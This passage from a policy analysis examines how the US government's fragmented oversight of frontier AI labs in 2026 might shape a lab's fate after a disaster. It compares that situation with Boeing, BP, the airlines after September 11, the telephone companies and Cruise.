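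The closest thing to a sponsor is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members named that day were Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

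Trump did not explain what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has only 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). All four leaders have other full-time jobs, and Ferguson's agency might have to investigate a lab for misleading consumers after a disaster.

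Kupor suggested that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies rather than having a single one, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The article also describes a split among the officials involved. Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael and David Sacks worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor played this down, saying that everyone agreed with the president that "we need to win", but that shared goal leaves open which companies should do the work.

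The task force's first decision was to commission a report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Sacks co-chairs that council. The conservative site RedState reported in *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) that he had pushed for the voluntary approach in Trump's June order on AI, arguing that mandatory licensing would let the largest labs capture their regulator. The report's advice on accountability may therefore stop well short of licensing.

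### Where the agencies pulled apart in 2026

Anthropic's dealings with the government that year show that one agency's decision did little to commit the others. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in March. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by April several agencies were asking the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. The NSA was already using it. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) noted that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that those tools threatened national security.

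The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian networks, power grids and hospitals from hackers. Anthropic had given its Mythos model to more than 40 companies and organizations but had only briefed CISA on what it could do, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The administration had spent the previous year shrinking the agency, which lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute.

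The Commerce Department's small testing center also lost influence. In early May it seemed the obvious place for AI safety testing. It had just signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the White House was also discussing having the Pentagon lead testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

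Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for assessing the most powerful models, and requires them only to consult the Commerce Department. The draft that circulated in May had left the commerce secretary out of the consultations, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

A week later, officials told the testing center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review models and how much the public would see. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let the center keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd,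 2026), he accepted that the security concerns were real but argued that open findings help researchers and companies avoid unsafe models, including Chinese ones.

The center's director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the center still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence (PBS News, 2026, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*).

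Meanwhile the NSA's role grew. In August one of its leaders said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA is well qualified to judge whether a model can break into computers, and there are good reasons to keep some of those findings secret. But after a disaster the public would want an explanation it could check, and the NSA would be the agency least able to publish its evidence, despite having the best access. The testing center would be better placed to explain what happened if it had a leader and permission to publish.

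The clearest conflict came over Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, which Anthropic released on June 9. A person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent the export-control letter that took the model off the market. The claim of approval comes from Anthropic's side, and officials may have learned something new before sending the letter. If the claim is accurate, one part of the government stopped a product that another part had cleared.

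The warning reportedly came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the letter to justify his own ban. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led the military's main AI office, told Breaking Defense that the episode looked like part of a vendetta (*How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon*, 2026). He said that even companies in favor with the administration would now see how suddenly it could do "major damage to their business models".

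The fifteen officials to whom Trump addressed his June memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also did not include anyone from Commerce, though they included the secretaries of the Treasury and Energy. Commerce, the department that could stop a model fastest, therefore had no assigned part in the government's plans for using AI models.

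The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes investigating and recovering from an AI failure, but the public text never assigns that work to anyone. A classified annex might do so for military and intelligence systems, but that would not settle who would respond if a commercial model caused the harm.

### The December timetable

On December 3, 2026 the task force and the six companies that had signed the White House accord agreed on dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

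| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

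The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. A lab could keep every promise and its model could still cause a disaster before the auditor had examined anything. The lab would then have a safety team, an audit contract, a published plan and standards it had written for itself.

The safety team works for the company, the company chooses the auditor, and the committee belongs to the company's board, so none of them makes a government official responsible for the lab. The task force can complain if a company misses a deadline, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding".

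Curi writes that Kupor and other officials defend this approach because they think audits and reports to boards carry consequences under securities law that rival traditional oversight. A director who has read an auditor's warning can't easily tell investors that all is well. This could make companies more careful, especially Anthropic, which now has public shareholders. It gives less leverage over OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares, although investors in private companies can also sue over fraud.

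After a disaster, however, securities law would mainly expose a lab to more lawsuits and perhaps an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, because it protects people who bought shares. The audit reports might help an inquiry discover what the company knew, but they would help the lab return to the market only if customers and regulators trusted an auditor that the lab had paid.

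### What Congress could build

Congress could create a sponsor, a regulator or neither. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Any new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

The duty of care in the Senate's September draft would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. Stan's September article, which drew on Reuters' reporting, described an unresolved fight over who would run the safety tests. No text was public yet. Two of the three senators leading the talks, John Thune and Ted Cruz, are Republicans who will lose their positions as majority leader and committee chairman in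 January, so the draft may change considerably or disappear.

A power to block releases would be of limited use after a disaster, because the model responsible would already be on sale. Unless the final text also let officials withdraw a released model, they would have to rely on export controls or persuasion. The power would matter more for the lab's next model. Someone in the government would have to decide whether that model was fit for release, and the decision would be close to the certification that labs now lack.

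In November, Amodei proposed a fuller system with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, and he has set out his plan in an essay, not a bill. Under the plan, officials would already have evaluators inside the lab when a disaster happened, so they could start looking for the cause at once. They could also stop a dangerous training run as well as a product. The evaluators might defend the lab afterward, since they would have known about its methods and might share the blame.

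Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He fears that the leading companies would help write rules that they can afford and new competitors cannot. This is a reasonable worry about any licensing system, and a lab that the government inspects and licenses would also gain a valuable relationship that a start-up lacks. Rules that applied only to labs spending billions of dollars on training would burden few small firms, but a low threshold could protect the leaders from competition. But a captured regulator would be about the closest thing to a sponsor that a private lab could have, so if Sacks is right, the plan would give the labs more protection after a disaster than they have today.

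The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would restrict advanced AI rather than sponsor it. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

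| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | The work after a disaster | The company after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September, with no public text | Continues, except for models the government blocks | Can challenge a block in court |
| Amodei's plan | One executive's proposal | Continues under inspection, and officials can stop a training run | Stays private, with a clearer way to return |
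| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not passed | Advanced development stops | Might keep selling older models, if they lack the banned traits |

A Department of Artificial Intelligence would give AI a single agency but not necessarily a sponsor, because the department's job would include stopping the labs' most advanced work. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because critics thought the promotion had weakened the regulation. Lawmakers who remember that history are unlikely to ask an AI regulator to argue for a lab's return after a disaster. The frontier AI bills that would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department wouldn't give the labs an advocate either.

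### Government takeover

A sponsor could also appear if the government took control of the labs. Some AI governance researchers expect this to happen gradually, through what they call soft nationalization. They think the government will rarely need to own a lab outright, because it can get the control it wants by other means, such as inspecting the lab, limiting its customers, vetting its staff, restricting its research or buying a stake. They expect officials to use more of these tools as national security concerns grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

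Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. The Commerce Department limited who could use Anthropic's models, the NSA asked labs to pause research on encryption and considered requiring security clearances, and the labs began showing models to officials before release. The June memorandum goes further for military and intelligence systems, directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. Contracts written on those terms would stop a lab's board from shutting down the military's copies of its models after a disaster.

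These measures give the government control over a lab without making any official responsible for the lab. Congress paid NASA's staff while the agency's flights were halted, but an official who restricts a model does not have to pay the lab's staff during the halt. This kind of soft nationalization protects the government's uses of AI and could leave the company worse off than if officials had ignored it.

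The argument against full nationalization is mostly practical. Private investors have put enormous sums into the labs, and Anthropic's market value alone exceeded $2 trillion for a time in November. That is about as much as Congress's annual spending bills provide for the military and every other agency combined. Google's AI work is hard to separate from its search engine and other products. American officials of both parties also tend to think private competition is why the country leads in AI.

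These objections might not hold after a disaster. A sufficiently frightened government would find ways around them, and after thousands of deaths a lab would be cheaper to buy and have fewer supporters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would launch its own project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028.

A single national project could share safety research that competing companies keep secret, and it could slow down without losing customers to a rival. But one mistake could affect the whole national effort, and there would be no other lab to compare results against. The project would also give one president direct control over the most powerful AI in the country. The president could order the project to ignore its safety staff, and no private rival would remain to refuse such an order.

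### Would a takeover protect the work?

A state-run frontier lab would have a single government sponsor if Congress paid for it. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, running the lab would cost about $69 billion a year, nearly three times NASA's budget. The lab could cover much of that by continuing to sell its models, but then it would depend on customers who might not come back after a disaster. Researchers could also leave, and the government can't force them to stay.

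Having a government sponsor does not guarantee that a program will last, either. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts, President George W. Bush announced in January 2004 that the shuttle would retire once the space station was complete. NASA resumed shuttle flights in 2005 and flew the last one in 2011. The government protected the program long enough to finish a job it wanted done, and it might treat a nationalized lab similarly.

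Whether a takeover would end the company depends on the form of the takeover. If the government bought the whole lab, the work would continue under a new owner, but the company would lose its independence. Other arrangements are milder. For example, private companies and universities run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories on government property. During the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, then handed over the work in 1946 and returned to its ordinary business.

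DuPont had a business to return to, and so would Google or SpaceX if the government took over only their most advanced AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic have little other business, so as government contractors they would keep only their names, a fee and some of their staff. Under the definitions used here, that would protect the work but not the company. The main exception is a small government stake. In 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel without a board seat, and Intel kept its managers and customers.

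### One sponsor or several patrons

The lack of a single sponsor may have helped the labs in one respect, because a program with one sponsor depends on that sponsor's support. The Energy Department was the main backer of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant physics experiment in Texas. When Congress lost patience with the project in 1993 and cancelled it after spending about $2 billion, no other agency wanted it enough to save it.

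Other parts of the government wanted Mythos and kept dealing with Anthropic after Hegseth's decision in February. If the Pentagon had been the company's only patron, that decision would have ended its government work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense that Mythos was so useful that the rest of the government was "kind of quietly walking back" what the Pentagon had done. The June memorandum also lets agencies use waivers of up to a year to keep a supplier they would otherwise have to drop, if national security requires it.

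Several patrons also means several agencies that can say no. Suppose that each of n agencies has a chance q of backing a lab after a disaster and a chance p of blocking it, and that they decide independently. Then

chance that at least one agency backs the lab = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

chance that no agency blocks it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of five agencies independently has a 20 percent chance of backing the lab and a 20 percent chance of blocking it, the lab has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one backer but only a 33 percent chance that nobody blocks it. Adding agencies raises the first figure and lowers the second. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what happened to Anthropic in June, when its supporters in government could not stop the Commerce Department from cutting off Fable 5.

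The weakest assumption is that the agencies act independently, because they all work for the president. He can overrule an agency that blocks help for a lab, and he can also stop an agency from supporting one, as he did when he told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. This makes the White House the real sponsor of every lab, whatever the formal arrangements.

The agencies that stood by Anthropic in the spring also had an easy choice, because they wanted a useful tool and nobody had died. They could support the company quietly by continuing to use its model. After a disaster, members of Congress would publicly ask each agency why it was still a customer. An agency with no formal responsibility for the lab could stop using its model, and another lab would usually be ready to take its place.

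## What happened to other private companies that governments needed

Some private companies that the government depended on have gone through disasters without a sponsor like NASA to argue for them. Five cases in the United States since 2001 ended differently. Congress rescued the airlines and gave the telephone companies legal immunity. Boeing and BP paid billions of dollars and stayed in business, while Cruise, a robotaxi company, closed.

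### Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people, 189 in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. The airliner had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the crew. According to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026), the crashes happened because pilots were unfamiliar with Boeing's changes to MCAS. Boeing later accepted responsibility for two employees who had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, about the changes.

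The government needed Boeing for fighters, tankers and other military aircraft. Government orders made up 37 percent of Boeing's revenue in 2023, 42 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, according to *Segment and Revenue Information*, part of its annual filing. These orders steadied the company in somewhat the way a public budget steadied NASA. Boeing's total revenue fell by $11.3 billion in 2024, but its government revenue fell by only about $1 billion. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was far too small to steady the lab in this way.

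The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, from March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash, to November 18, 2020, according to its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020). The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required airlines to fix each plane and retrain their pilots before flying it again. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, and its airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

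The grounding covered only one family of airliners, and Boeing's military business continued. On July 13, 2020 (Air Force Materiel Command, *F-15EX*, 2020), with the 737 MAX still out of service, the Air Force awarded Boeing nearly $1.2 billion for eight F-15EX fighters. Boeing (2020) put the ceiling for the whole program at $23 billion. The Air Force held no competition because it believed only one company could supply the aircraft, according to the contract record on HigherGov, a procurement database. In the U.S. Air Force's *DAF awards contract for first lot of F-15EX fighter aircraft*, General Mike Holmes called the plane the most affordable and immediate way to refresh an aging fleet.

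The criminal case against Boeing lasted more than five years. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to defer prosecution while it reformed. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms that December, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

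On March 21, 2025, while the criminal case was still pending, the Air Force chose Boeing to develop its next fighter, the F-47, after what the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Awards Contract for Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) Platform, F-47* (2025) called a "fair and thorough" selection. Four days later O'Connor ordered a trial, but it never took place. In May prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea and signed a two-year agreement not to prosecute.

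Most of the $1.1 billion that the appeals court described as fines was not a fine. Under the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing owed a further penalty of $243.6 million, about one day of its 2025 revenue. It also had to pay $444.5 million to the victims' families, on top of $500 million from the 2021 deal, and spend $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programs.

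The Pentagon's need for Boeing may not explain why the company avoided a conviction. A guilty plea could have threatened Boeing's government contracts, although agencies could have waived the restrictions, according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. In the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025), however, prosecutors gave other reasons for dropping the case, including the risk of losing at trial, Boeing's improvements and closer inspection by the FAA. They added that the families of more than 110 victims supported a settlement or did not oppose one. A year earlier, when the military needed Boeing just as much, the department had been ready to see it convicted.

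Other families fought the dismissal. O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025 because he thought he had no authority to refuse, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The appeals court turned the families down in March 2026 and declined to rehear their case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

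Boeing could also have borrowed public money. The 2020 pandemic aid law provided up to $17 billion in loans for businesses critical to national security. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said the program was created with Boeing and General Electric specifically in mind, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Treasury said to weigh safeguarding US$17B in aid for Boeing, GE* (2020), but both companies raised cash from investors instead. By December 2020 the Treasury had approved only 11 loans, worth about $736 million in total, Mnuchin told a congressional commission (*Statement of Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin*, 2020).

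Those loans covered losses from the pandemic, not from the crashes. But under their eligibility rules, any company with a valid top secret facility clearance counted as "critical to maintaining national security". Anthropic later obtained such a clearance. If Congress reused the rule after an AI disaster, a lab with a clearance might qualify without having to persuade anyone that it was indispensable to the country.

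### BP

On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was closing off in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. Explosions on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. BP was one of the US military's largest fuel suppliers, selling it at least $1 billion worth a year. Those sales were less than 1 percent of BP's revenue, and other oil companies could supply the same fuel.

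At the end of May the Interior Department stopped every company's new deepwater drilling in the Gulf. A federal judge blocked the order in June, but the department issued another in July and lifted the ban on October 12. BP's rivals lost work for about four and a half months because of an accident at BP's well, although wells already in production kept pumping. BP received a permit for a new deepwater well in the Gulf in October 2011.

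The ban on contracts came much later and applied only to BP. On November 28, 2012, 13 days after prosecutors filed criminal charges, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the company from new federal contracts. The agency cited a "lack of business integrity" and called it standard practice in criminal cases, according to GBH's *EPA Temporarily Halts New Federal Contracts For BP* (2012). The EPA eventually suspended 25 BP entities. It left existing agreements in force and coordinated with the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the military's fuel, according to the EPA's statement in Offshore Energy (2014). The military could therefore still take deliveries under contracts it had already signed.

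BP's exploration company pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and to obstructing Congress, the third criminal conviction of a BP company since 2007, according to the EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014). In August 2013 BP sued to end its suspension from new federal contracts, and three months later the EPA proposed a longer exclusion. They settled on March 13, 2014, 15 months into the suspension, and BP agreed to five years of outside checks on its ethics and safety. BP (2014) announced that day that it was again eligible for new government contracts. This let it bid in an auction of Gulf drilling leases a week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA lifts ban on BP winning federal contracts* (2014).

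The government gave BP no money. BP agreed to pay $4 billion in the criminal case and about $20.8 billion in a 2016 settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states. It could deduct most of that settlement from its taxes, so the public bore part of the cost. A federal law capped BP's liability for economic damage at $75 million, not counting cleanup costs, but BP waived the cap under intense public pressure. Congress had written the cap with much smaller spills in mind.

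After the Deepwater Horizon accident, BP sold large parts of its business to raise money and replaced its chief executive, but it kept its shareholders. Three years later it was smaller but had the same name and most of its customers.

### The airlines after September 11

Terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001 with four airliners belonging to American Airlines and United Airlines. The government needed the airlines for travel and trade, and for war, because US carriers promise the Pentagon aircraft to move troops in an emergency. The FAA closed the country's airspace that morning and let commercial flights resume two days later.

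On September 22, 2001, President George W. Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which offered airlines up to $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It limited the September 11 liability of the two carriers whose planes were hijacked to the insurance they already had, and created a public fund for the victims. About 97 percent of the families of the dead took money from the fund, which meant giving up the right to sue the airlines. The fund paid out about $7 billion.

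Congress had only days to act because insurers had announced that they would withdraw most of the airlines' cover against war and terrorism, and airlines needed that cover to lease planes and use many airports. The law also let the government help with insurance.

The airlines were rescued quickly, even though it was unclear how much they were to blame. In 2001 they were responsible for the security checkpoints that the hijackers passed through, so the victims' families had a plausible negligence claim. However, federal rules at the time allowed passengers to carry small knives.

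The law kept the industry going but did not save every airline. The board that ran the loan program guaranteed only about $1.6 billion in loans. In December 2002 it turned down United, which filed for bankruptcy five days later. United kept flying, but its shareholders eventually lost almost everything.

### The telephone companies

After September 11, the NSA began intercepting some Americans' international communications without the warrants the law normally required. It needed help from companies such as AT&T because their networks carried the traffic. *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, and customers filed about 40 lawsuits, which together could have cost the companies billions of dollars. The harm was to privacy, and nobody died. No official halted any part of the companies' business.

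In July 2008, in the FISA Amendments Act, Congress gave the companies immunity for what they had already done. It was conditional. A judge had to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified one of several things, the most important being that:

- the president had authorized the surveillance between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007
- its purpose was to detect or prevent a terrorist attack
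- the company had received a written request or directive from the attorney general or the head of an intelligence agency
- the document stated that the president had authorized the activity and that officials had determined it was lawful

The attorney general could also certify that a company had not helped at all, and could keep the details secret. A judge could reject a certification that lacked substantial evidence. A federal court dismissed the lawsuits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld most of that decision in 2011.

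Supporters of the law argued that the companies had acted in good faith and that no company would cooperate next time if these were ruined. Opponents replied that large companies had lawyers who could check the government's requests against the surveillance statutes. One company, Qwest, had reportedly refused to hand over call records without a court's approval. The public paid no money, but customers could no longer win damages from the companies. They could still sue the government.

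### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The department judged the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and it never carried passengers without a human driver again. In November 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

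In December 2024, General Motors, which owned about 90 percent of Cruise and had spent more than $10 billion on it, stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money that expansion would take, so the accident was probably only part of the reason. It moved engineers to driver assistance for ordinary cars.

No government agency depended on Cruise, and none argued for its return. The United States did not need Cruise to keep competing with China on self-driving cars, because Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept carrying passengers in San Francisco. That competition could have been an argument for bringing Cruise back, since less than three months before the accident a House subcommittee had held a hearing on self-driving cars whose title included the words "Beating China".

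### What separated rescue from punishment

The outcomes might depend on whether an outside enemy caused the harm, whether the company had acted at the government's request, or whether the government could turn to a substitute.

| Company | What happened to it | Public money | Outside enemy? | Government request? | Substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | One airliner grounded for 20 months; penalties, but no conviction | None for the crashes | No | No | Not for some military aircraft |
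| BP | Convicted, with no new federal contracts for 15 months; paid more than $20 billion | None, apart from tax deductions | No | No | Yes |
| US airlines | Two days without flights; liability capped | Up to $5 billion in grants, $7 billion for victims, and loan guarantees | Yes | No | For any one airline, but not for all |
| Telephone companies | No halt; lawsuits dismissed | None | No | Yes | No |
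| Cruise | Lost its permits and closed | None | No | No | Yes |

Five hand-picked cases can suggest a pattern but not prove one. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and these cases cover only four. The cases are also famous, so they may misrepresent how governments usually behave. Such a list would miss any company that officials quietly helped before its troubles became news.

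**An outside enemy.** Congress helped the airlines far more generously than the other companies, and it is much easier to defend paying a company that terrorists attacked than one that caused the deaths itself. But an enemy's attack does not guarantee a rescue. Libyan agents bombed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988, killing 270 people. Pan Am had carried troops for the Pentagon for decades, yet the government let it collapse in 1991. A jury later found that it had committed willful misconduct in its baggage checks. The attack was only one of Pan Am's problems. Other American airlines could also take over its routes, whereas in 2001 the whole industry was in trouble at once.

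**A government request** fits the telephone companies' case closely, because Congress made it a condition of their immunity. It also fits the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Hencely*. But a request is not reliable protection. The Agent Orange manufacturers had government orders and still did not recover their settlement money. The telephone companies did better because Congress passed a law protecting them, and the government still wanted access to their networks.

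**Whether the government had a substitute** explains the most, although it doesn't fit every case. The government could do without Cruise, and the company disappeared. It could buy fuel elsewhere, and it shut BP out of new contracts for more than a year. It could not replace the telephone networks or the whole airline industry, and Congress acted to protect both. Boeing fits less well. The Air Force had no other source for the F-15EX, but it had a choice of companies for the F-47 and still picked Boeing while the criminal charge was pending. The 737 MAX also had no ready substitute, since Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, had years of orders to fill, but this did not bring the plane back sooner.

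Prosecutors also accused all three punished companies of misleading the authorities, which none of the three explanations covers. Boeing's employees deceived the FAA, a BP company obstructed Congress, and Cruise omitted the dragging from its report. The telephone companies kept a secret too, but the government had asked them to.

Concealment matters for a lab because its employees would know things about a model that investigators did not. OpenAI did not tell Australia about the Medicare breach for about three months. A similar delay after a fatal disaster could turn an accident into a criminal case. However, all three companies that concealed information had also caused the injuries, so five cases are too few to separate the effect of the concealment from the effect of the harm.

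### Which case a frontier lab most resembles

If a lab's ordinary commercial model caused many deaths through the lab's own fault, as in the power grid failure example, BP would be the closest case for a rich lab. Such a lab gets a tiny part of its revenue from federal contracts, as BP did, and several rivals could take over its government work. Officials might stop the whole industry for a few months, then single out the responsible company when prosecutors file charges. Anthropic could probably pay a bill of BP's size and survive.

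Drivers and airlines can't tell whose oil went into their fuel, so BP's sales never depended much on trust, and its wells elsewhere in the world kept earning money. A lab would lack that advantage and be closer to Cruise, because a business that connects an AI model to its own systems knows whose model it is.

A lab that depends on new funding is also closer to Cruise in that its investors could close it by withholding money. California's suspension still allowed Cruise to test with human drivers, and the company continued for more than a year with GM's money. It closed when GM stopped funding it. OpenAI's investors could do the same to OpenAI.

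The airline case is relevant if a foreign government or a terrorist group causes the disaster. It fits best if the attackers steal a model, as the hijackers seized the planes, and if the attack threatens several labs or their insurers at once. The comparison is poor if the attackers bought a subscription, because victims' families would ask why the lab had sold them one. Either way, Congress would probably find it easier to create a victims' fund than to pay grants to companies worth a trillion dollars.

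A lab would resemble the telephone companies if the harm came from work that the NSA or the Pentagon had asked it to do. It would need proof of that request, since the 2008 law required a written one stating that officials considered the activity lawful. The government sometimes deals with labs more informally, as when the NSA asked them to pause their research on encryption. Deaths would also make immunity much harder to pass than it was for surveillance, where few people could show that the program had harmed them personally.

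A lab would probably prefer to be compared to Boeing, but at present that comparison is the weakest. For it to hold, the lab would need to supply something the government could not buy elsewhere, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos, and earn enough from it to steady its income. It would also need a regulator like the FAA whose approval could persuade customers to come back. Even then, its commercial products could stay off the market as long as the 737 MAX did.
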